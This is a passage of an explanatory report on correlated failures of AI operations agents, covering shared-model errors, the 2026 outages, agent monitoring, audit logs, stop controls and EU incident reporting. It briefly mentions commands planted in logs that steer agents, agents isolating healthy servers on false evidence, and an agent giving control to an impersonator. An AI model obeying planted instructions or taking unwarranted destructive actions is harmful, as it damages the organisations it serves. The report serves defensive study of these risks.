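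A single correlation figure can't show how bad the worst month would be. With a correlation of about 0.1, about 7 organisations might fail in 99 months out of 100 and about 323 in the remaining month. Alternatively, about 9 might fail in nearly every month and all 1,000 in one month out of 1,000. Both patterns average 10 failures a month.

If each failure cost an insurer $1 million, its expected bill would be $10 million a month in every case. If failures were independent, $20 million would cover the bill in more than 99.8% of months. Under the first of the two correlated patterns, the bill would be about $323 million in one month out of 100, and there is a 70% chance of at least one such month in ten years.

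A company can't see any of this in its own tests. The retailer might measure a failure rate of 1%, decide that one serious failure every eight years is tolerable, and be right about its own risk. It would probably test in ordinary months, when the rate in the first pattern is only 0.7%, so the agent might look slightly safer than it is. Somebody has to compare failures across organisations to find the correlation.

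### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Companies could reduce the correlation by choosing different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. For pairs of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

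One study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public ranking run by Stanford. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second ranking, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models agreed in this way 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

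Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more. The researchers estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the estimate was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

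Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. A hard question often has one tempting wrong answer, which people would choose too. If the answer key contains a mistake, two good models may also give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

The 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it also can't be used as the correlation in the retailer's calculation. For example, if two models each get 20% of questions wrong, both will be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 5.6% if the correlation is 0.1. In either case, they could give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

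### From test questions to agents' actions

A multiple-choice test gives every model the same questions and the same few possible answers. Agents at two companies read different logs, use different tools and follow different instructions, so even identical models may reach different conclusions. Their failures should therefore be less alike than their test answers suggest.

Agents' actions may also be more alike than their diagnoses. The retailer's agent has only four ways to intervene. Two such agents could blame a slow checkout on different causes and both restart it, when the right response was to leave it alone.

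Kim and colleagues came closer to real decisions by simulating a job market. Twenty employers, all using the same job description, each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. But some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. The simulation therefore shows that different models produce similar decisions, but not how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

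In the tests of operations agents described earlier, some failures were shared by all the systems in a test, while another depended on the model. Every agent in *SREGym* jumped to conclusions, and every model in OpenSec took containment action against harmless targets. But the commands that Shah planted in logs usually worked on Llama 3.3 70B and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Two models with similar failure rates may fail on the same cases or on different ones. In the comparison by Bi and colleagues, Codex failed 13.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 14.4% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The share of cases failed with both models could be anywhere from 0% to 13%, and would be about 2% if the failures were independent.

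The retailer can measure the overlap on its own stored incidents. Suppose it runs two agents on 200 cases and each fails 20. With independent failures, both would fail about two of the same cases. If both fail 11 of the same cases, the correlation is:

(0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The engineers should then read those 11 cases and count how many would have led to the same wrong action.

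### Gary Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has argued that an unreliable AI system is dangerous if it is widely deployed and has access to things that matter, even if it isn't superintelligent.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took some organisations days. In *Don’t look up*, Marcus asked why anyone would think the world was ready for artificial general intelligence if one bug could take down airlines, banks and shops. He wanted the industry to make software more reliable before rushing out chatbots, and he objected to letting AI write more of the code.

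CrowdStrike's failure supports the part of Marcus's argument about wide deployment, because the computers all received the same file rather than infecting one another. It supports the part about AI less, because no language model chose the action. Marcus has to assume that companies will come to depend on models as heavily as they depended on CrowdStrike, and that models will fail as uniformly.

The first of three good replies is that deployments differ. One company's agent can isolate servers while another's can only write tickets, so the same bad judgement does damage only at the first company. This holds as long as companies choose their own settings, but many will keep the supplier's defaults. Azure SRE Agent's incident response plans, for example, start in Autonomous mode.

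Human checks and limits on agents' actions can also interrupt a failure. If 1,000 shops' agents all tried to isolate every checkout server, a cap of one server each would keep most of the shops open. Human checks may work less well in a shared failure, because every company needs them at once. A supplier can phone one customer back to confirm a warning, but it may not manage 300 calls in an hour.

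The third reply is that a supplier of common software can fix a shared fault once for everybody, while 1,000 different faults would each need their own repair. This advantage is real, but its size depends on how quickly the supplier can find the fault and how much work each customer still has to do.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 makes it possible to check these replies against events.

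From 12 to 13 November, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft had installed a defective fix in July in the *gateway*, a group of servers that receives customers' connections and passes them on. Information Age obtained Microsoft's preliminary report and wrote in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* that the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without any visible problem. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to it.

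The load on the gateway's servers also rose because Teams had switched its traffic to the same gateway about 15 hours before the outage, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If the remaining servers shared the traffic evenly, the missing capacity meant that each had to carry about 16% more. When some of them stopped responding, Microsoft's software moved their traffic to the others, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling had caused the incident.

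On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router in Arkansas, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the technician forced the installation through and the network flooded with messages. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

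Both accounts could be true, since a bad installation might have exposed the incompatibility. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the transportation secretary has requested an independent investigation.

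On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase blamed delayed transactions on a software bug in its internal systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official cited by Fox Business traced the problem to a software release from earlier that day. Customers of other banks complained too, but a Chase spokesperson said those banks were affected only when they dealt with Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

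On 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency went offline. The agency reported "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and gave no further cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed several of the outages to AI tools finding security flaws so quickly that organisations had to install many *patches*, or security fixes, at once on systems not designed for such rapid change. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that he called his assessment preliminary, and that his written statement named no affected systems and established no common cause.

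### The claim about hurried patches

Organisations had more patches to install. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, says in the same article that emergency patches often go into core systems without full testing. This makes Warner's explanation plausible in general, but confirming it for any particular outage requires evidence about that outage.

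The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after patches for PHP, a widely used programming language in which AI had helped find flaws. "That is what has happened at the NSA today," he added (Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, 2026). The agency has confirmed only the maintenance.

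Botched patches may have been linked to JPMorgan's outage, but this is unconfirmed. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Warner's office told Fortune botched patches were linked to the bank outages. She also relays a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. This is compatible with JPMorgan's own account, since a software release can include security patches, but the bank has not publicly said that its release contained any.

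Microsoft's outage fits the claim poorly. The company rolled out the July fix over several weeks, which doesn't suggest an emergency, and it has not said that the fix closed a security flaw. According to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Warner himself excluded the FAA, whose trouble he attributed to physical upgrades of fibre-optic lines.

Some experts still found so many failures in one week suspicious. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called coincidence "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) and suggested that a shared vendor, update or dependency might be the cause. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent was very unlikely but would not rule it out.

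How improbable the cluster is depends on how often such outages normally happen. If newsworthy outages occur independently at an average of one a week, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year contains six or more is about 3%. At two a week, the chance is 58%. Reporters also pay more attention to small failures after a big one, which raises the apparent rate. A rush to patch could produce a cluster even without a shared vendor, because each organisation would be more likely to break something in the same month.

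### How the replies held up

These published accounts describe people and businesses that depended on a shared email service, a shared air traffic network or the same bank. None describes one AI agent misleading another. Microsoft's servers did overload one another, but this happened within one company's equipment.

The connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read a customer's Microsoft email both returned errors during the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A company paying for both suppliers' models would still have had trouble using either one to read its email.

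The argument that deployments differ holds up fairly well. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could leave the faulty gateway and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. But Teams had helped to cause the overload the previous day by switching to the gateway that Exchange used. A backup can therefore fail because too many others are using it, as could happen if 1,000 companies all switched to the same second model when the first one went down.

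Technical limits and human judgement had mixed results in containing failures. Microsoft had divided its gateway into thousands of separate units so that a failure in one would not reach the next. The failure spread between units anyway, for a reason Microsoft described only as a separate issue. At the FAA, some radio and radar stayed available, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. People chose to halt departures, which protected passengers but led to a great many cancelled flights.

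The idea that a supplier can fix a shared fault once had the least support. Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to establish that missing servers, not extra traffic, were causing the overload. They then had to write an update, because their usual tools could not quickly reverse a change from July. Each server had to be removed from service, restarted, updated, restarted again and returned to service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Servers that came back too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

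A model supplier might do better, because if a new version caused the trouble, the supplier could return every customer to the old one without touching customers' computers. Going back wouldn't fix a weakness that every version has, such as treating false explanations in logs as true. It also wouldn't undo what the agents had already done, so each customer would have to find the accounts its agents had locked and the deliveries they had cancelled.

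### What the retailer can check

The retailer can start by noting which company ultimately supplies each entry in its list of inputs and its map of effects, because two products with different names may run on the same model or in the same data centre.

| What the retailer shares | What it can check | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which model and version each agent uses, including those inside bought products | A second model for the most harmful actions |
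| The information feed | Where each feed gets its entries, and whether two feeds repeat the same mistakes | A source that collects its own evidence |
| The service provider | Which tools stop working if one cloud or email service fails | A second provider with enough spare capacity |
| The fallback | Whether staff can work for a day without the agent or email | Regular practice, and phone numbers stored offline |

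**A second model.** Suppose the agent wrongly wants to isolate the payment server in 1% of harmless incidents, and a second model has the same error rate. If the retailer requires both to agree, the chance of a wrong isolation is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the two models' errors are independent, both make the same mistake 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% for one model. With a correlation of 0.1, the rate is about 0.11%. With the 0.5 from the earlier example, it is about 0.5%, so the second model would prevent only half of the mistakes. Requiring both models to agree would also block some correct actions. If each model recognises 95% of real attacks, independent models would both recognise only about 90% of them.

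Asking the second model to grade the first one's diagnosis has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated less accurate models, because it accepted their wrong answers when it gave the same ones itself.

A second feed helps only if it doesn't copy the first. In 2013, a trading program could have waited for a second news agency to report the explosions, but reposts of AP's tweet would have added no evidence. The retailer can check whether old mistakes in one address list also appear in the other. If they do, it should treat the two lists as one source.

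During the Microsoft outage, some staff in Britain's National Health Service used paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some hospitals still cancelled operations, so a manual fallback may preserve only part of the normal service. If the retailer lost its agent, three analysts working eight hours each could check 480 alerts, less than 5% of a day's total. They should start with the rules whose alerts are most often right. One rule fires 50 times a day, and five of those alerts are real problems. Checking all 50 would take two and a half hours of analyst time and uncover half of the day's attacks and serious faults.

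### What only suppliers and regulators can see

The retailer can find out which model it uses, but not how many of its suppliers, competitors and delivery companies use the same one. The model's provider knows how many customers run each version and can notice when 200 of them report the same odd behaviour in one afternoon, whereas each customer would see only a single incident.

Even with that knowledge, spreading customers across more models makes large partial failures more common, although it makes total failure far rarer. Suppose 1,000 organisations all use one model, which has a 1% chance each month of failing everywhere at once. If they were split equally among four models that failed independently, each with the same 1% chance, the chance of all 1,000 failing together would fall to one in 100 million. But the chance of at least 250 failing would rise from 1% to almost 4%, because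 any of the four models could fail. Spreading customers out is still worthwhile if the harm grows faster than the number of failures, for instance when no shop in a region can take payments and customers have nowhere else to go.

A single company has little reason to make this choice for others' benefit. If the most popular model is also the most accurate, the retailer will want it too. A regulator can consider the combined risk, at least in industries it already supervises. After the JPMorgan outage, officials from the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, began calling banks within minutes to find out whether the problem was contained, according to an unnamed source in the Khaleej Times article. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act already sets rules for financial firms' technology, as CityNews' *The Outage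 Flu of 2026* (2026) notes in an article about dependence on a few cloud providers.

Suppliers also decide how fast a change reaches all their customers. A supplier that gives a new model to 1% of its customers first will catch faults that appear often, but it can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Microsoft released its July fix gradually over weeks, and the fix caused no trouble until the load was high enough. Testing at peak load on current hardware would have been more likely to expose the defect.

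After the outage, Microsoft set a goal of deploying urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, according to IBTimes UK. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days. Faster deployment would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw but also leave Microsoft less time to notice a bad fix before every customer had it.

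## Noticing a failure, stopping the agent and repairing the damage

An agent that acts on false information often appears to be working normally. When the retailer's agent isolates a healthy server, the tool call is valid, because the server exists and the agent has permission to isolate it. The agent's report gives a believable reason. If customers then can't pay, the company may log the incident as "payment server unavailable", which is accurate but leaves out that an agent disconnected it. Ordinary monitoring detects crashes and errors, and the agent has produced neither. The retailer therefore has to monitor what its agent does as well as how its servers are running.

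### Warning signals

None of these signals proves that the agent has failed, but each is a good reason for an engineer to look.

| Signal | Example at the retailer | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in actions per hour | Four isolations or account locks in one hour | A real attack |
| A sudden drop in flags | 50 in a day instead of about 209 | Engineers have removed a noisy rule |
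| Actions without supporting evidence | The agent isolates a server but cites no record that names it | The link to the record is broken |
| Many actions based on one record or address | One network address justifies six isolations | One intruder is using that address |
| Repeated reversals | Engineers reconnect three servers in a week | The threats were real but have passed |
| Complaints from connected companies | A supplier asks why its orders have stopped | The supplier's own software has failed |

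The retailer can set the first threshold from its own history. Suppose the agent normally isolates a server or locks an account an average of 12 times a day. If these actions are independent, an hour with three or more will occur by chance about every three days, and an hour with four or more about every 24 days. Alerting an engineer at four would therefore cause few interruptions. Real attacks would add some, since responding to one often takes several actions at once.

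A failed log search can make an agent close alerts that it should have flagged, so a drop in the number of flagged alerts deserves attention. Wrongly closed alerts produce no unusual actions, and the first sign of the mistake may be a customer's complaint days later.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list signals for 14 kinds of threat. They suggest counting the tool calls each request triggers and watching the queue of calls waiting to run, since a queue that keeps growing may mean the agent is making too many calls. They also suggest comparing the telemetry that programs send with what arrives, which could reveal missing or altered records. This is a position paper and does not measure how well the monitoring works, so the retailer would have to find out how many failures each signal catches and how many false warnings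 it adds.

### What to record

An engineer investigating a wrong action needs to trace it back to the evidence behind it. For each action, the retailer should store:

- the alert that started the investigation, and the incident number
- every record the agent read, with its source and who could have written to it
- the versions of the model and its instructions
- the rule or person that allowed the action
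- the exact tool call, its time and its result

When a record turns out to be false, the engineer can use the same information to search for that record, which should find every other action that relied on it. A log that contains only tool calls isn't enough for this search. Adding the agent's written explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it may omit a record that influenced the decision.

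*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that companies should also record how information changes before it reaches the model. For example, when an investigation grows too long, the surrounding software may replace its early steps with a summary. The paper cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An engineer who sees only the final tool call can't tell whether the agent ignored the instruction "do not isolate more than one server" or a summary had left it out.

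The design writes a short record at eight points, including when a tool result enters the model's input, when the agent saves something to memory and when it passes work to another agent. Each record contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the content, and the hash of the previous record. If somebody alters or deletes a record, the hashes no longer match. The records go to a store that the agent can't edit.

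Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 staged runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a lost constraint or a reused approval. The results for three kinds of log were:

| What the log contains | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard records of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
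| The full design | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between each piece of information and its source, the design identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. This supports storing those links, but the test favours the design because the researchers chose faults that its records were meant to expose. The design gave no false warnings in 120 harmless runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, it would give up to about 250 false warnings a day if the retailer's agent investigated all 10,000 daily alerts.

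The basic checks were fast, typically taking less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the records were small, averaging 524 bytes. At 20 records per investigation, the retailer would store about 105 megabytes a day, plus the full text of whatever the agent read. Shah and Kathrotia have not tested the design with live models in a company's production systems, and their version for agents that operate websites and desktop programs through screenshots is only a proposal. They also acknowledge that an attacker might steer an agent towards a route that nobody logs.

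### Why stopping the model may not stop its actions

Switching off the model stops it making new decisions, but other software may still carry out those it has already made. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent has queued a message for another service and made a reservation there. An engineer cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and confirms that its process has ended. The other service can still complete the reservation because it has already accepted the message.

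| What the engineer does | What it confirms | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The software received the request | Work already under way continues |
| Ends the agent's process | That process has stopped | Other services finish jobs it gave them |
| Revokes its token | That token no longer works | A second credential created with the token still works |

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In at least one configuration of each, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This often happened because the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that the cancellation did not interrupt.

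Approval could fail in a similar way. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the request paused only that action. If the agent had requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. At the retailer, an engineer might refuse to let the agent isolate a server and then discover that it had already locked the accounts mentioned in the same plan.

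Khan's basic tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that the frameworks can let unapproved actions through, but not how often this happens. When Khan connected real models and gave them tasks designed to expose the problem, unapproved actions went through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoided the problem.

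Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a task that starts when the agent stops sending a regular signal. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first. The retailer may have a similar setup, since companies often use software that restarts any program that stops responding.

Khan, like Zhu and Wang, therefore puts the barrier outside the agent, at the point where an action takes effect. In Zhu and Wang's design, each connected service rejects any action that depends on the cancelled authority, even if the agent requested it before the cancellation. In their tests, a late action still went through when they only cancelled the task, but not when the barrier was in place. These tests involved no real outside services, and the method can't confirm a stop at a supplier whose software offers no way to check. In that case, their system reports the result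 as unknown, however long it has waited. The retailer's incident form should also allow "unknown" as an answer.

The retailer must also control who can order a stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop control should require a staff login and work without the agent's cooperation.

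### The order of response

Once an engineer suspects that the agent is acting on something false, the retailer should:

1. **Stop new actions.** Block the agent's tools in the software that executes them, and cancel every waiting request.
2. **Withdraw access.** Revoke the agent's credentials, including any that it created or passed to another agent.
3. **Preserve records.** Copy the logs, the agent's inputs and the state of the affected systems before anyone restarts them.
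4. **Find related actions.** Search for everything the agent did because of the same false record, including alerts it closed and tickets it wrote.
5. **Reverse what staff can reverse.** Check first that the original threat was false, because reconnecting a compromised server would let the intruder back in.
6. **Warn recipients.** Use the map of recipients to contact everyone who may have acted on a false message, and ask them to confirm the correction.
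7. **Restart with less authority.** Let the agent read and recommend, but not act, until engineers have fixed the cause and replayed the incident.

The sixth step should sometimes come earlier. For example, if a supplier's software will cancel deliveries within ten minutes, one person should phone the supplier while another secures the retailer's own systems.

Withdrawing access is easier if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares an account with the software that updates stock levels, revoking that account will stop the updates too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would make revoking a credential also cancel every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. It also points out that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in closed environments, issues new credentials on restart and invalidates the old ones.

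A restart should also begin a new session with the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which engineers undid an agent's steps, but the server running the model kept data from those steps. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the stored data fixed every case.

Bilal and colleagues propose a written contract for each level of autonomy, covering the permitted tools, required evidence, use of time and calls, rollback duties and audit records. If the retailer had such contracts, the engineer on duty could lower the agent's autonomy by one level during an incident without inventing new limits.

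### Twelve payment servers

The times, loads and costs in this case are invented. For its biggest sale of the year, the retailer has replaced its single payment server with 20 smaller ones, each running at 44% of capacity. The old limit of one isolation a day applied only to the old server. An engineer in a hurry has replaced that limit with one of 12 isolations an hour. The retailer has also hired a new backup company, but nobody has added that company's network address to the approved list.

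At 20:00 the backups start on one server after another, a minute apart. An alert rule detects a program reading an entire payment database. The agent checks the network equipment's records, which show more than a gigabyte going to an unapproved address. These records meet the retailer's requirement for trusted evidence because they are genuine and come from a separate source, but one harmless backup caused both signs of an attack.

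| Time | What happens | Servers connected | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:03 | The first alert starts the agent | 20 | 44% |
| 20:07 | The agent isolates the first server, then one more each minute | 19 | 46% |
| 20:12 | It also locks the account of the engineer who installed the backup software | 14 | 63% |
| 20:17 | It isolates the eleventh server | 9 | 98% |
| 20:18 | It isolates the twelfth, and payments begin to fail | 8 | 110% |
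| 20:19 | The limit blocks the next request and alerts an engineer | 8 | 110% |
| 20:22 | The engineer blocks the agent's tools and cancels four waiting requests | 8 | 110% |
| 20:24 | She revokes its credentials and starts copying the records | 8 | 110% |
| 20:30 | A colleague recognises the address, and the backup company confirms it by phone | 8 | 110% |
| 20:31 | A search for the address finds the other actions | 8 | 110% |
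| 20:34 | Staff reconnect two servers, and payments recover | 10 | 88% |
| 20:44 | Staff reconnect the last two | 20 | 44% |

Customers notice nothing during the first 11 isolations. The agent's report describes an intruder copying data from one server after another, and every new backup seems to confirm it. The engineer can't rule out a real theft until 20:30, so she is right not to reconnect anything before then.

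The search at 20:31 finds the 12 isolations, an account lock that has already expired, a warning to a supplier that is still waiting for approval, and three tickets that blame an intruder. Staff delete the warning and mark the tickets as wrong so that no agent later uses them as evidence.

Payments fail for 16 minutes, which costs the retailer $48,000 at $3,000 a minute. If a warning had reached the engineer at the fourth isolation, at 20:10, and she had blocked the tools three minutes later, the agent would have isolated only seven servers. The other 13 would have run at 68% of capacity, and no payments would have failed. A limit of three isolated servers at a time would have kept the load at 52% without anyone having to respond.

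Cancelling the waiting requests also prevents a second incident. At 21:07, 23 minutes after everyone thought the problem was over, the first isolation would have stopped counting towards the hourly limit. The software could then have executed the oldest waiting request and disconnected a healthy server.

### Working without the agent

Without the agent, the retailer's staff can read only a small share of the alerts. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that when a service has to continue, a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. The retailer can't wait for that handover while the agent is taking one harmful action after another, so it should prepare the replacement in advance, with fixed rules for the most urgent cases and a list of the alerts that staff should read first.

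The model's provider may also become unavailable without warning. The agent then stops answering, which can look the same as an evening with no incidents. The retailer can detect this by sending the agent a harmless test alert every ten minutes and notifying an engineer if no answer arrives. The fixed rules, the stop control and the tools for reconnecting servers must work without the model, and at least two people on each shift should know how to use them.

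An outage can also interrupt a repair. If the agent stops after isolating a checkout server but before testing it, nobody will reconnect the server. The retailer's software should therefore keep a list of unfinished actions outside the agent.

When the provider comes back, the retailer also has a backlog to clear, which would be about 2,500 alerts after a six-hour outage. Its 28 copies of the agent can handle 420 alerts an hour, but about 417 new ones arrive each hour, so clearing the backlog would take about a month. Acting on old alerts is also dangerous, because engineers may already have fixed the fault. The retailer should start with the newest alerts and let the agent investigate, but not act on, any alert more than 30 minutes old.

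If the retailer switches to a second provider's model during an outage, that model should only read data and recommend actions until it has passed the retailer's own tests, even if engineers have to do more of the work that night.

### What financial firms must report

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, applies to banks, payment companies, insurers and other financial firms. They must report *major* incidents, meaning those that seriously harm the systems behind critical or important functions. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a firm must send three reports to its national authority:

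- a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice
- a final report, with the root cause, within a month of the latest fuller report

These rules don't cover an ordinary retailer, though a bank or payment company that it uses may have to report. The duty depends on the harm. If a bank's agent wrongly isolated 12 servers, the bank would have to report the outage if it was serious enough, but not if customers noticed nothing.

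The national authorities pass the reports to the European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee EU banking, insurance and financial markets, and to the European Central Bank. These bodies can therefore see patterns that no single firm can. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. About 8% affected more than ten countries, and failures at outside companies caused 29%. The monthly figures rose when a central payment system failed in February and when Spain and Portugal lost power in April.

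Both of those events were already public. A shared weakness in agents would be harder to recognise, because firms choose the cause they report from five broad categories: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. No category is specific to decisions by AI systems. If one false security feed misled agents at 40 banks, some banks might report a system failure and others an external event. An analyst would have to find the connection in the banks' written explanations.

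The data also have gaps. About 15% of the major incidents that firms reported in 2025 had no final report by the cutoff date, so the authorities left them out of the analysis. The system doesn't record small failures, even if they occur at hundreds of firms. The authorities plan to combine incident reports with a register of firms' technology contracts, which could help them find a common supplier.

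### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents involving *high-risk* AI systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these reports go to national authorities. The draft guidance dates from September 2025. AI CERTs, a commercial website, summarises its deadlines as two days for widespread violations or harm to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

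Most of the AI Act's general provisions began to apply in August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, but the rules for high-risk systems did not. In July the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that restarts a shop's servers doesn't appear to belong to either group, so the retailer would probably not have to report its 12 isolated servers under the Act, even after those dates.

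The amendment does bring some reports together. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports about them. If another company builds an agent on the same model, reports about that agent may go to a national authority instead. Reports of a weakness in one model could then be split among several authorities, with each receiving only a few.

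For most event-response agents outside finance, neither law gives an authority enough reports to detect a failure shared by several organisations. The retailer can still send its findings to the company that sold it the agent and to the model's provider. A useful report would include the false record, the model version and the action that followed, so the provider could look for the same sequence at other customers.
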